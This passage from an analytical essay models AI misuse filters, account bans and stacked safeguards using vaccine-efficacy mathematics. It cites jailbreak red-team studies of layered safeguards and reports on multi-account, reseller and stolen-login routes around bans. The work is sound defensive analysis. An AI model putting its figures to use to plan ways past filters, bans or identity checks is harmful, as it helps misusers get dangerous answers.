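This is the boosting formula with q in place of 1 − e and r in place of b. With a miss rate of 1%, it gives these success rates:

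| Chance that a block leads to a ban | 1 attempt | Up to 10 | Up to 100 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 63% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 9% | 44% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 6% | 9% | 9% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Let r be the chance that a blocked attempt leads to a ban. When r is 1, a leaky filter works like an all-or-nothing one, as in Park's model. When r is 0.01, a block is about as likely to lead to a ban as an attempt is to succeed, so the user has about an even chance of succeeding before being banned. From there, raising r tenfold or cutting the miss rate tenfold would lower that chance to about 9%.

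Strict bans also make it less important to know what kind of protection a filter gives. Without bans, the 4.4% success rate in Anthropic's chemical-weapons test could mean a chance of between 4.4% and 99% of getting an answer within 100 attempts. If every failed attempt counted as a block and led to a ban, the chance would be 4.4% for either kind of protection. If one block in ten led to a ban, it would be between 4.4% and 32%.

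Bans are more effective against projects that need many answers. With q and r both at 1%, a user has a 50% chance of getting one answer before a ban, but only a 0.1% chance of getting ten separate answers. The 0.1% figure assumes each answer is as hard to get as the last. A user who finds a universal jailbreak may get the other nine without another block.

### New accounts

Immunity from a booster stays with the person, but a ban applies only to an account, so someone with several accounts can keep trying. With 100 accounts, each banned at its first block, they have a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% chance of getting an answer from the leaky filter in the table, the same as with 100 attempts on one account and no bans. They need 69 accounts for a 50% chance if every block leads to a ban, but only eight if one block in ten does.

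Opening new accounts can raise a banned user's chance of success only to what it would be without bans. If the filter is all-or-nothing, a request it blocks on one account will also fail on the other 99, so the chance stays at 1%. For the mixed filter in the previous section, the chance would be 22%. These figures assume that users learn nothing between accounts, but in practice they can use what they learned from one ban to do better on the next account.

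Identity checks make each new account harder to get. At a miss rate of 1%, with a ban at every block, a user goes through 100 accounts on average to get one answer. This costs almost nothing if an account needs only an email address, but $5,000 if each one costs $50 to verify. (The $50 is an illustration.)

### What companies report

According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, about eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic's *Platform Security*, 2025, and *System Trust and Reporting*, 2025).

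| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 |

The 2026 total includes bans for breaking the terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported country, so many of the bans may be unrelated to misuse filters. In the model, such bans resemble weak exposures because they can remove a user who has not made a harmful attempt. To estimate r, we would need to know how many attempts the filters blocked and how many of those blocks led to a ban. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists "repeated violations" as one ground for a ban, which suggests that a single block is often not enough.

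Some bans follow an investigation by staff. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, from cyberattacks to biological misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts in each case. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts that OpenAI banned, both probably from China. Investigations can take time, so a user may get many answers before the ban. The formula doesn't account for the additional answers, because it counts a user as successful after one.

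The number of bans also doesn't measure how many people came back. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links malware development to one Russian-speaking operator with multiple accounts. Another group used temporary email accounts for one-off sessions, according to Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT*. A ban has very little effect on such a group, since it was going to abandon the account anyway.

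Organisations can do this on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. Their alleged aim was to copy Claude's abilities rather than get dangerous answers, but the case shows how many accounts a well-funded group can obtain. If a leaky filter misses one attempt in 10,000, a user with 24,000 accounts would have a 91% chance of getting at least one dangerous answer, even if each account is banned the first time it is blocked.

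People who can't open accounts themselves can buy access. Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026), in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, describe resellers in Beijing who forward customers' requests to Claude and ChatGPT through accounts registered abroad. If the developer bans one of these accounts, the reseller can move the customer to another. Vedomosti's *Покупатели серого доступа к Claude принесли Anthropic до $2,3 млрд* (2026) reports that a market of middlemen has grown up around Claude, and that they constantly look for accounts to replace blocked ones.

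Identity checks have created a market for getting past them. Life.ru's *В России появился теневой бизнес на подтверждении аккаунтов Claude* (2026) reports that sellers in Russia get accounts through Claude's checks with documents belonging to citizens of other post-Soviet countries. The report relies on a Telegram channel, so it is weak evidence of how common this is. Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins* (2026) cites research by the security company Okta, which found sellers of stolen log-ins offering bulk discounts and money-back guarantees. If someone misuses a stolen account, a ban also locks out its rightful owner.

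Enforcement costs the developer money too. Customers who broke Anthropic's rules brought in an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), which cites the company's filing for a stock market listing.

### Banning harmless users by mistake

A mistaken ban hurts a harmless user more than a false refusal does, because they lose the whole service instead of one answer. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans, or nearly 11% of those that users appealed, up from about 3% in the previous six months. The 42,000 are only 0.4% of all bans, but few banned users appealed. If the bans that weren't appealed were wrong just as often, there would be about 1.2 million mistaken bans in total. The true number is probably lower, because wrongly banned users have more reason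 to appeal.

Stricter bans stop more misuse but also catch more harmless users. Suppose a harmless user sends 2,000 requests a year and the filter wrongly refuses 0.05% of them at random, close to the refusal rate of Anthropic's final 2026 cascade. This user gets one false refusal a year on average. The table compares this user's risk of a ban with the chance that a misuser gets an answer from one account at a miss rate of 1%.

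| Rule | Misuser gets an answer | Harmless user banned within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ban at every block | 1% | 63% |
| Ban at one block in 10, at random | 9% | 10% |
| Ban at one block in 100, at random | 50% | 1% |
| Ban at the third block in a year | 3% | 8% |
| Ban at the tenth block in a year | 10% | almost never |

Banning users at their third block stops more misuse than giving each block a one-in-ten chance of triggering a ban, and it bans fewer harmless users. This is because someone who keeps making harmful attempts soon reaches three blocks, while most harmless users never do.

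In practice, some users get more false refusals than others. A biologist or security researcher may ask legitimate questions every day that resemble misuse. If they averaged ten false refusals a year, they would have a 54% chance of being banned within a year, even under the ten-block rule. Developers can reduce this risk by checking who such users are and giving them a looser filter, as Anthropic does with Claude Mythos.

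## Do stacked filters multiply their protection?

Developers usually put several filters around a model so that one can catch what another misses. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), if the filters fail independently, the probability that an attack gets past all of them is the product of their miss rates. Two filters that each miss 10% of harmful attempts would together miss 1%, and three would miss 0.1%. The true figure is higher if attempts that get past one filter also tend to get past the others.

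### The joint miss rate

Suppose either of two filters can block an attempt, so the attempt succeeds only if both miss it. Let M₁ be 1 if the first filter misses the attempt and 0 if it blocks it, and define M₂ the same way for the second. The product M₁M₂ is 1 only when both filters miss, so the joint miss rate is the average of M₁M₂.

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities vary together. Here the averages are the miss rates, q₁ and q₂. The covariance is the correlation, ρ, multiplied by both standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability q and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)), which gives:

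joint miss rate = q₁q₂ + ρ√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂))

For two filters with miss rates of 10%, this comes to 1% + 9% × ρ:

| Correlation, ρ | Joint miss rate | Chance that the second filter misses what the first has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5 between the two filters' misses, the stack lets through 5.5 times as much as multiplying their miss rates would predict, but still 45% less than one filter would. The second filter adds no protection only when it misses everything the first one misses.

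When filters' misses are negatively correlated, the stack protects better than the product of their miss rates implies. Medical tests can also have negatively correlated misses, as *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* explains for COVID-19. Antibodies can take weeks to appear, and by then a PCR test, which looks for the virus itself, is likely to be negative. Each test therefore tends to find the cases the other misses.

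Correlations are hard to compare between stacks because the highest possible correlation depends on the filters' miss rates. If one filter misses 5% of attempts and another misses 20%, the joint miss rate can't exceed 5%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.46. Two filters with equal miss rates can have a correlation as high as 1, so 0.46 would be well short of their worst case.

### Independent layers and independent attempts

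The formula covers a single attempt. Over many attempts, the result also depends on whether each filter misses at random, as with leaky protection, or has fixed gaps, as with all-or-nothing protection.

As an illustration, take two filters that each miss 10%, either of which can block. Their failures are either independent of each other or completely shared, so that both filters miss exactly the same attempts. These are the success rates:

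| Each filter's misses | Failures of the two filters | After 1 attempt | After 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Independent | 1% | 63% |
| Random | Shared | 10% | over 99.9% |
| Fixed gaps | Independent | 1% | 1% |
| Fixed gaps | Shared | 10% | 10% |

The success rate on the first attempt depends on whether the layers miss independently of each other, and how fast it rises after that depends on whether each new attempt is independent of the last. In a test with one attempt per request, a stack with random, independent misses would let through a tenth as many requests as a stack whose layers share the same fixed gaps. After 100 attempts per request, it would have let through more than six times as many as the stack with shared gaps.

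A stack can also mix the two kinds of miss. Suppose the first filter always misses the same 10% of requests, while the second misses 10% of attempts at random. The stack lets through 1% of requests on the first attempt but 10% within 100 attempts, because a user whose request the first filter misses will almost certainly get past the second eventually. The second filter therefore adds almost no protection against users who try 100 times.

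### Why separately built systems fail together

Engineers faced the same problem with safety-critical software. Some systems run two versions of a program, written by separate teams, so that one can do the job if the other fails. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reviews the theory of when both versions fail at once.

The central model, by Eckhardt and Lee, gives each input x a difficulty, θ(x). This is the probability that a program picked at random from all those that teams might write will fail on x. If two teams work independently, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is:

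E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product of the two failure rates. The second is the variance of difficulty, which is above zero unless every input is equally hard. Even programs written in isolation therefore fail together more often than the product predicts. When one program fails, the input was probably hard, so the other is more likely to fail too.

Littlewood and colleagues give an example with five possible inputs. One of them makes up 99% of use, and no program fails on it. On each of the other four, a program has between a 10% and 70% chance of failing. A single program fails 0.58% of the time overall, so multiplying the rates for two programs gives a joint failure rate of about 0.003%. Both programs actually fail together 0.37% of the time, which is more than 100 times as often, so adding the second program prevents only about a third of failures.

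The model also applies to filters if requests take the place of inputs. In an earlier illustration, a filter's miss rate varied between requests according to Beta(0.1, 9.9), with a mean of 1%. If a second filter has the same miss rate as the first on every request, and their misses on any given request are independent, together they miss 0.1% of attempts. That is ten times the 0.01% predicted by multiplying their mean miss rates. The chance that one of these filters misses the same request twice in a row is also 0.1%. Because some requests are harder to catch than others, a second filter helps less than multiplying the means predicts, and repeated attempts succeed less often than the leaky formula predicts.

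*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that use different methods. Each method has its own difficulty for each input, and the covariance between the two difficulties replaces the variance. If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and both fail together less often than the product of their failure rates.

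In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson tested whether versions of a program fail independently by running 27 of them on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, groups of three that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, though some groups were less reliable than some single versions.

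### A vaccine and a drug against malaria

Protection seems to multiply in one medical example. A trial in Burkina Faso and Mali gave young children the malaria vaccine RTS,S, four monthly courses of preventive drugs each rainy season, or both. Over three years, there were 278 cases of malaria per 1,000 child-years with the vaccine alone, 305 with the drugs alone and 113 with both. The combination prevented about 60% of the cases that remained with either measure alone. The benefit lasted, and PATH's *Dramatic reductions in malaria cases and deaths continue over five years* reports a reduction of nearly two-thirds over five years.

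If protection multiplies, each measure should cut the risk by the same fraction whether or not a child has the other. The trial could not test this directly, because every child received at least one of the two. Cairns, Barry and colleagues (2022), in *The duration of protection against clinical malaria*, instead compared its results with those of earlier trials:

| Measure | Efficacy on top of the other measure | Efficacy alone, in earlier trials |
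|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, first six months after the third dose | 76% | 68% |
| Drugs, first month after a course | 87% | 88% |

Neither measure seems to weaken the other. The vaccine's figure may be higher in the combination trial because children had their doses just before the malaria season. A trial in Bangladesh, described in *Community perspectives on mass malaria vaccine and drug administration*, assigns 100 villages to vaccination, drugs, both or neither, so it could test more directly whether their protection multiplies.

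The drugs and the vaccine also don't weaken at the same time. The drugs prevent over 90% of cases in the first two or three weeks after a course, but their effect begins to fade after about 21 days and is gone by about day 45. The vaccine's efficacy stays fairly level for six months, and in Littlewood and Miller's terms, something that stays level has no covariance with anything else.

Malaria parasites can't look for a gap that both measures share, but a person trying to get past a stack of filters can.

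### Rules and AI judges

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often several filters all missed the same dangerous action. The filters check what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database. The test set had 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. One filter was a list of 174 text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

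| Stack | Miss rates alone | Product | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The joint miss formula gives a correlation of about 0.43 between the two judges. Yang also converts each result into an equivalent number of independent layers, n, by solving qⁿ = joint miss rate, where q is the geometric mean of the filters' miss rates. In a stricter count, which treats an action referred to a human as missed, a pair of judges was equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 layers. Rules combined with one judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. All four judges together were equivalent to only 1.65, and using judges from different companies gave no clear advantage.

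A filter's accuracy on its own did not predict how much it added to the stack. An update to the rules cut their miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the update caught nothing that a stack of three judges would have missed. Miss rates also depended on how referrals to a human were counted. One judge made many referrals, and its miss rate was 1.4% if they counted as caught but 9.8% if they counted as missed.

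The results fit the theory that different methods find different cases hard, since rules match text while judges interpret it. The share of the judges' correlation that comes from difficulty is uncertain, because Yang's estimates ranged from 32% to 62% depending on how difficulty was measured. The study also found no sign of a correlation between rules and judges, but this doesn't prove that they are independent. The rules missed 53% of a set of actions they had not been designed for, so even a fully independent rule layer would have stopped only about half of what the judges missed.

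Nobody in this study was trying to get past the filters. Someone who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them, and the stack would then protect no better than the judges alone.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a stack against attacks that adapt to it. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 with weak safety training:

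- a filter for improbable text
- a filter for unusual characters and symbols
- a guard model, which is a separate language model trained to classify requests and answers as safe or harmful
- two probes that read the model's internal activations at different depths
- an added instruction that primes the model to refuse
- a component that runs several altered copies of a request and goes with the majority response

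Any one of these can stop an attack. The main attack was an automated search that used 100 harmful requests and adjusted its prompts to each safeguard.

Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that people often confuse three quantities when they discuss whether layers fail together:

| Quantity | How to measure it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vulnerability | Attack each safeguard separately | Whether the same requests succeed against each |
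| Joint failure | Give every safeguard the same prompts | Whether two safeguards miss the same attempt |
| Stack success rate | Attack the assembled stack | How often an attacker gets past everything |

The joint miss formula covers only cases where the same prompt gets past both safeguards. Two safeguards can both be vulnerable on the same request but to different prompts, with each blocking the prompt that gets past the other.

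Correlations in vulnerability between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding the guard model, which blocked almost everything. This suggests that the safeguards share weaknesses, but no pair was clearly more correlated than repeated runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguards. The researchers did three such runs because the attack involves chance, and the results had an average correlation of 0.62 with each other.

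They then controlled for the difficulty of each request, measured by how often it succeeded against the unprotected model. This reduced the average correlation by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. Most of the apparent overlap between safeguards therefore came from some requests being easier to get answered than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

The joint-failure test used 800 prompts produced by the attacks. Four of the seven safeguards let the model's own answer through at least 770 times. Two of them had a correlation of 1, but only because neither blocked anything. A high correlation can therefore mean that two filters share a blind spot or that both are useless against the attack. Running the same prompts without any safeguard distinguishes the two cases.

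These were the success rates of the main attack:

| Safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| Best single safeguard apart from the guard model | 65% |
| All six apart from the guard model, predicted | 47% |
| All six apart from the guard model, measured | 57% |
| Guard model alone | 3% |
| All seven | 2% |

The 47% prediction is the share of requests on which separate attacks on each of the six safeguards all succeeded. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions between the layers, but chance could explain much of it. If two attacks on the unprotected model each had a 74% success rate, with a correlation of 0.62 between them, both would succeed on only about 67% of requests. The prediction for the two probes was also 67%, while the measured rate was 75%, about the same as with no safeguards. A gap of this size would therefore appear even if the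 probes did nothing.

The guard model's 3% miss rate also depended on the attack. In a second attack, a language model revised its own prompts after reading the target's replies. It got past the guard model 19% of the time, with about a thirtieth as many tries as the first attack. Without safeguards, the second attack succeeded 22% of the time, so the guard model's efficacy was only about 13% against it, compared with 96% against the first. The 13% may be slightly too low, because attacks on a safeguard could start from prompts that had already worked on the unprotected model. Multiplying the 3% by other filters' miss rates would therefore give a very misleading answer for the second attack.

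The researchers repeated the main attack on Llama-2-7B, which refuses more readily. The attack succeeded 15% of the time without safeguards, 6% with the six weaker safeguards, and in none of 300 attempts with all seven. With only the best of the six, it succeeded 5% of the time, so the other five added no measurable protection.

Both models have about 7 billion parameters and are far weaker than the leading models of 2026. The study also covers only single-message attacks. Its correlations are least reliable for the strongest filters, which fail so seldom that there are too few failures to compare. Attackers who can tackle layers one at a time may also get through sooner than the product of the layers' failure rates predicts.

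### When both filters must agree

In the stacks so far, any filter could block an exchange on its own, so each one could also block harmless requests. A simple cascade blocks an exchange only if both of its filters flag it. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls these two ways of combining medical tests the OR rule and the AND rule.

Let J be the result of the joint miss formula for two filters' miss rates, and K the result of the same formula for their false refusal rates, f₁ and f₂. The two designs then have these error rates:

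- if any filter can block, the stack misses J and wrongly refuses f₁ + f₂ − K
- if both must agree, it misses q₁ + q₂ − J and wrongly refuses K

As an illustration, suppose each filter misses 10% of harmful attempts and wrongly refuses 5% of harmless requests. For simplicity, both kinds of error have the same correlation:

| Correlation | Misses, any can block | False refusals, any can block | Misses, both must agree | False refusals, both must agree |
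|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9.75% | 19% | 0.25% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 7.4% | 14.5% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 10% | 5% |

With independent errors, the cascade misses 19 times as many harmful attempts as the other stack but makes about a fortieth as many false refusals. The two designs perform more alike as their filters' errors become more correlated, and at a correlation of 1 both perform like a single filter.

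A developer can reduce the cascade's misses by making the first filter more sensitive. If the first filter misses 1% of harmful attempts but flags 10% of harmless requests, and the second filter is unchanged, the cascade misses 10.9% and wrongly refuses 0.5%. The second filter then checks only about a tenth of the traffic. Anthropic's production cascade also has a sensitive first stage, but it combines both scores instead of requiring two separate flags, so these formulas don't describe it exactly.

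Alotaibi and Ahmed found that stacking safeguards could cause more false refusals than testing each one alone would suggest. They used 100 harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones. At least one of the seven safeguards refused 60 of them when tested alone, but the stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. The attack's randomness can't explain this gap, because these requests involved no attack. Two of the safeguards change the text that the model receives, and together they caused refusals that neither caused alone.

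For Vicuna, adding the other six safeguards to the guard model reduced the main attack's success from 3% to 2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding them also raised false refusals on these requests from 26% to 83%. On a separate set of 400 harmless requests chosen to test for excessive refusals, the full stack refused 398.

### Why most flagged exchanges can be harmless

Even an accurate stack mostly flags harmless exchanges if misuse is rare. Let π be the share of exchanges that are harmful, q the stack's miss rate and f its false refusal rate. The share of flagged exchanges that are harmful is then:

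π(1 − q) / [π(1 − q) + (1 − π)f]

Suppose 100 exchanges in a million are harmful. With the filters from the last illustration and independent errors, the results are:

| Design | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Share of flags that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| One filter | 90 | 49,995 | 0.18% |
| Two filters, any can block | 99 | 97,490 | 0.10% |
| Two filters, both must agree | 81 | 2,500 | 3.1% |

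Blocking an exchange when either filter flags it catches nine more harmful exchanges than one filter does, but also causes about 47,500 more false refusals. A human reviewer would have to read nearly 1,000 exchanges flagged by this design to find a harmful one, compared with about 32 for the cascade. If the developer banned users for every flagged exchange, almost all the bans would fall on harmless users under any of these designs.

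Lowering the false refusal rate raises the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful much more than lowering the miss rate does. If a stack missed 10% of harmful exchanges but wrongly refused only 0.05% of harmless ones, 15% of the exchanges it flagged would be harmful. Cutting its miss rate to zero would raise that share only to 17%.

The cascade's 3.1% also depends on the two filters wrongly refusing requests independently of each other. Both may flag the same chemistry student's question, and Alotaibi and Ahmed found that their safeguards, tested separately, tended to refuse the same harmless requests. If the correlation between the filters were 0.5 for both kinds of error, the cascade would flag about 26,000 harmless exchanges instead of 2,500, and only 0.3% of the exchanges it flagged would be harmful.

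## What changes when harm does not spread between users?

A stack of filters acts only on the exchanges that pass through it, and has no equivalent of the indirect protection a vaccine gives unvaccinated people. One user getting a harmful answer does not make the next user's attempt more likely to succeed, unless the two share a way past the filter. Removing transmission from the epidemic model shows how much of a vaccine's benefit depends on it.

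### Exposure from outside

In an epidemic, the hazard for each unvaccinated person rises and falls with the number of infectious people. Suppose instead that the germ comes from soil or an animal, so a person's risk doesn't depend on how many others have caught it. Let Λ be an unvaccinated person's total hazard over the whole period. That person's risk, h, is then 1 − exp(−Λ). For vaccinated people, the earlier formulas for a constant hazard still hold, with Λ in place of λT.

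Let E be the efficacy over the whole period, meaning the fraction by which the vaccine lowers h. If a share c of the population has the vaccine, the share that catches the infection is (1 − c)h + c(1 − E)h, which simplifies to:

h(1 − cE)

Unlike the final-size equations, this calculation needs no trial and error. It doesn't include R0, because nobody infects anybody else, and without R0 there is no herd immunity threshold. Infections fall in a straight line as coverage rises, and they reach zero only if everyone has a vaccine that never fails.

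The case that Lee and colleagues simulated makes a useful comparison. R0 was 2.5, and half the population had a vaccine with 60% efficacy. Without vaccination, that epidemic infects 89% of people, so Λ is 2.5 × 0.89, or about 2.2. The columns "without transmission" hold everyone's exposure at that level:

| Share infected | All-or-nothing, with transmission | All-or-nothing, without transmission | Leaky, with transmission | Leaky, without transmission |
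|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 50% | 62% | 63% | 74% |
| Unvaccinated people | 71% | 89% | 79% | 89% |
| Vaccinated people | 29% | 36% | 47% | 59% |

Without transmission, unvaccinated people have the same 89% risk as if the vaccine did not exist. Vaccinated people are also worse off than in an epidemic, where the vaccine reduces both the number of exposures they face and their risk at each one. With the leaky vaccine, 59% of vaccinated people become infected, so an efficacy of 60% per exposure is only 34% over the whole period.

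The kind of protection matters almost as much when harm does not spread between users. The gap between the leaky and all-or-nothing vaccines shrinks only from 13 percentage points to 12. All of it now comes from vaccinated people, whose risk is 23 points higher with the leaky vaccine.

Changing the coverage makes the straight line visible:

| Coverage | All-or-nothing, with transmission | All-or-nothing, without transmission | Leaky, with transmission | Leaky, without transmission |
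|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89% | 89% | 89% | 89% |
| 25% | 70% | 76% | 78% | 82% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | 63% | 74% |
| 75% | 27% | 49% | 42% | 67% |
| 100% | 0% | 36% | 0% | 59% |

With these values the herd immunity threshold is exactly 100%, so vaccinating everyone is just enough to prevent an epidemic. If people caught the germ only from an outside source, vaccinating everyone would still leave 36% infected with the all-or-nothing vaccine and 59% with the leaky one. Transmission also makes the last doses prevent more infections than the first. Raising coverage from 75% to 100% prevents 27 infections per 100 people with the all-or-nothing vaccine and 42 with the leaky one, whereas going from zero to 25% prevents 19 and 11. Without transmission, each extra quarter of the population vaccinated prevents the same number, about 13 with the all-or-nothing vaccine and 8 with the leaky one.

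Deciding whom to vaccinate first also becomes simpler. Contagiousness no longer matters, so doses prevent the most infections when they go to the people whose own risk falls the most. These are the people at highest risk if the vaccine is all-or-nothing, and people with heavy but not extreme exposure if it is leaky. A leaky vaccine with 60% efficacy per exposure most benefits someone with a 78% risk of infection, lowering it by 33 percentage points. It lowers a 20% risk by 11 points and a 99% risk by 15.

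### Direct and indirect effects

The infections that a vaccine prevents without any help from reduced transmission are its direct effect. Lin and colleagues derive formulas for it. If Z* is the final size of an epidemic with no vaccination, the direct effect, as a share of the population, is:

- all-or-nothing: ceZ*
- leaky: c(exp(−(1 − e)R0Z*) − exp(−R0Z*))

Both formulas keep exposure at its level in the unvaccinated epidemic, so they count exactly the infections that the vaccine prevents in the model without transmission. The rest of the benefit is the indirect effect. In the case above, the all-or-nothing vaccine prevents 39.4 infections per 100 people, 12.6 of them indirectly, and the leaky vaccine prevents 26.2, 11.1 of them indirectly. Removing transmission therefore removes 42% of the leaky vaccine's benefit, compared with 32% of the all-or-nothing vaccine's.

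The direct effect of either vaccine grows linearly with coverage. The indirect effect grows at an increasing rate up to the herd immunity threshold, then shrinks as people who had relied on others' vaccination get vaccinated themselves. With a perfect vaccine and an R0 of 2.5, the threshold is 60% coverage. At that coverage, the vaccine prevents 54 infections per 100 people directly and 36 indirectly. At full coverage, it prevents 89 per 100, all directly.

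Simulations can separate the two effects by running the same epidemic twice. *Direct and indirect effects of influenza vaccination* compares a model in which the vaccine works with one in which it is useless, and tracks vaccinated and unvaccinated people separately in both. The run with the useless vaccine shows how many people in each group would have caught the infection anyway, so if the working vaccine leads to fewer infections among the unvaccinated, that benefit must be indirect.

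An example by Haber, retold by Lin's group, shows how indirect effects can change a decision. A town has 10,000 people in 2,000 households and only 4,000 doses of vaccine. Health workers could vaccinate everyone in 800 households, or two people in each of the 2,000. The second plan works better against a contagious disease, because the two vaccinated people in each home also protect the others. If people caught the disease from their environment rather than from each other, both plans would prevent the same number of infections. Likewise, if misuse doesn't spread between users, it makes no difference whether the covered users are on one service or many.

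Indirect effects can be large. Lin and colleagues cite a programme in Canada that vaccinated 83% of children against influenza and reduced infections in unvaccinated people by 61%. They also cite Gavish's model of a COVID-19 booster campaign, in which direct protection accounted for only about 54% of the cases prevented. If harm does not spread between users, a filter that worked as well as those boosters would provide only that direct 54% of the benefit. Some vaccination campaigns also come close to having no indirect effect, however. Lin and colleagues mention studies of school programmes in US counties that found little.

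Outside a simulation, researchers need to study whole communities to measure indirect effects. A traditional efficacy trial measures only the direct protection of vaccinated people, as *Assessing Vaccine Herd Protection by Killed Whole-Cell Oral Cholera Vaccines* explains.

*Designs for Vaccine Studies* describes studies of such "dependent happenings", events whose risk to one person depends on what happens to others. The designs compare a population that has a vaccination programme with one that has none. Four comparisons are possible, and the earlier example gives these reductions in risk:

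| Comparison | All-or-nothing, with transmission | All-or-nothing, without transmission | Leaky, with transmission | Leaky, without transmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: vaccinated and unvaccinated people in the same population | 60% | 60% | 41% | 34% |
| Indirect: unvaccinated people with and without a programme around them | 20% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Total: vaccinated people in one population and everyone in the other | 68% | 60% | 48% | 34% |
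| Overall: everyone in one population and everyone in the other | 44% | 30% | 29% | 17% |

Without transmission, the direct and total figures are the same, and the overall figure is the direct one multiplied by coverage. A developer could measure a filter's whole effect by comparing users who have the filter with similar users who don't, as long as the users it blocks don't cause the same harm by other means.

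### Infections that people do not pass on

Tetanus doesn't spread from person to person. The bacteria that cause it survive as spores in soil and animal droppings and infect people through wounds. An unvaccinated farmer therefore runs the same risk whether or not the neighbours are vaccinated, and no level of coverage produces herd immunity. Vaccination can't eradicate tetanus either, because the spores remain in the soil. Health agencies count a district as having eliminated tetanus in newborns once it has fewer than one case a year per 1,000 live births.

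One person's tetanus vaccination does protect another in one situation, when a pregnant woman passes antibodies to her baby. The antibodies protect the baby for the first weeks of life. The mother in effect gives her baby some of her own direct protection. This does not depend on reducing transmission, and it does not protect other women's babies.

Rabies has both patterns. People usually catch it from an animal bite and almost never give it to anyone else, so vaccinating a person protects only that person, and the total benefit grows in proportion to the number of people vaccinated. Dogs do infect each other, and they cause most human cases. Vaccinating dogs above a threshold can stop the virus from circulating, which also protects unvaccinated people.

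Japanese encephalitis resembles rabies in this respect. Mosquitoes carry the virus from pigs and wading birds to people, but infected people don't have enough of it in their blood to infect more mosquitoes. Even a vaccine against a contagious disease can have almost no indirect effect if very few people in a place are vaccinated. Vaccinating one tourist, for example, makes that tourist safer but has no noticeable effect on the local epidemic.

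Attempts to misuse an AI come from users' own intentions, much as tetanus comes from soil rather than from other people, so blocking one user does not reduce how often others try. The public still benefits when a filter stops someone from building a weapon, but that benefit is proportional to the number of harmful answers prevented, and no level of blocking makes the remaining misuse die out by itself.

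### The trade-off between coverage and efficacy

For filters, the share of misuse that remains is 1 − cE. Suppose that 80% of misuse attempts go through filtered services, that the filters stop 95% of these, and that without filters attempts would succeed equally often everywhere. Then 1 − 0.80 × 0.95, or 24%, of misuse remains. A vaccine with the same coverage and efficacy would prevent an epidemic of any infection with an R0 below about 4.2.

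Of the 24 points, 20 come from attempts that no filter checks and only 4 from attempts that the filters miss. Better filters can reduce only the 4 points, so even a perfect filter would leave 20% of misuse. Raising efficacy from 95% to 99% leaves 20.8%, while raising coverage from 80% to 90% leaves 14.5%.

Whenever the share of attempts outside the filters is larger than the miss rate, halving that share prevents more misuse than halving the miss rate. In the illustration, that share is 20% and the miss rate is 5%.

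For users who keep trying, the relevant miss rate is the one over all their attempts. Suppose every harmful request would succeed without a filter, and each user makes ten attempts at a request. A leaky filter that misses 5% of single attempts then lets through 40% of requests, which changes the order of priorities:

| Coverage and efficacy per attempt | Misuse remaining, one attempt | Misuse remaining, ten attempts at a leaky filter |
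|---|---|---|
| 80% and 95% | 24% | 52% |
| 80% and 99% | 21% | 28% |
| 90% and 95% | 14.5% | 46% |

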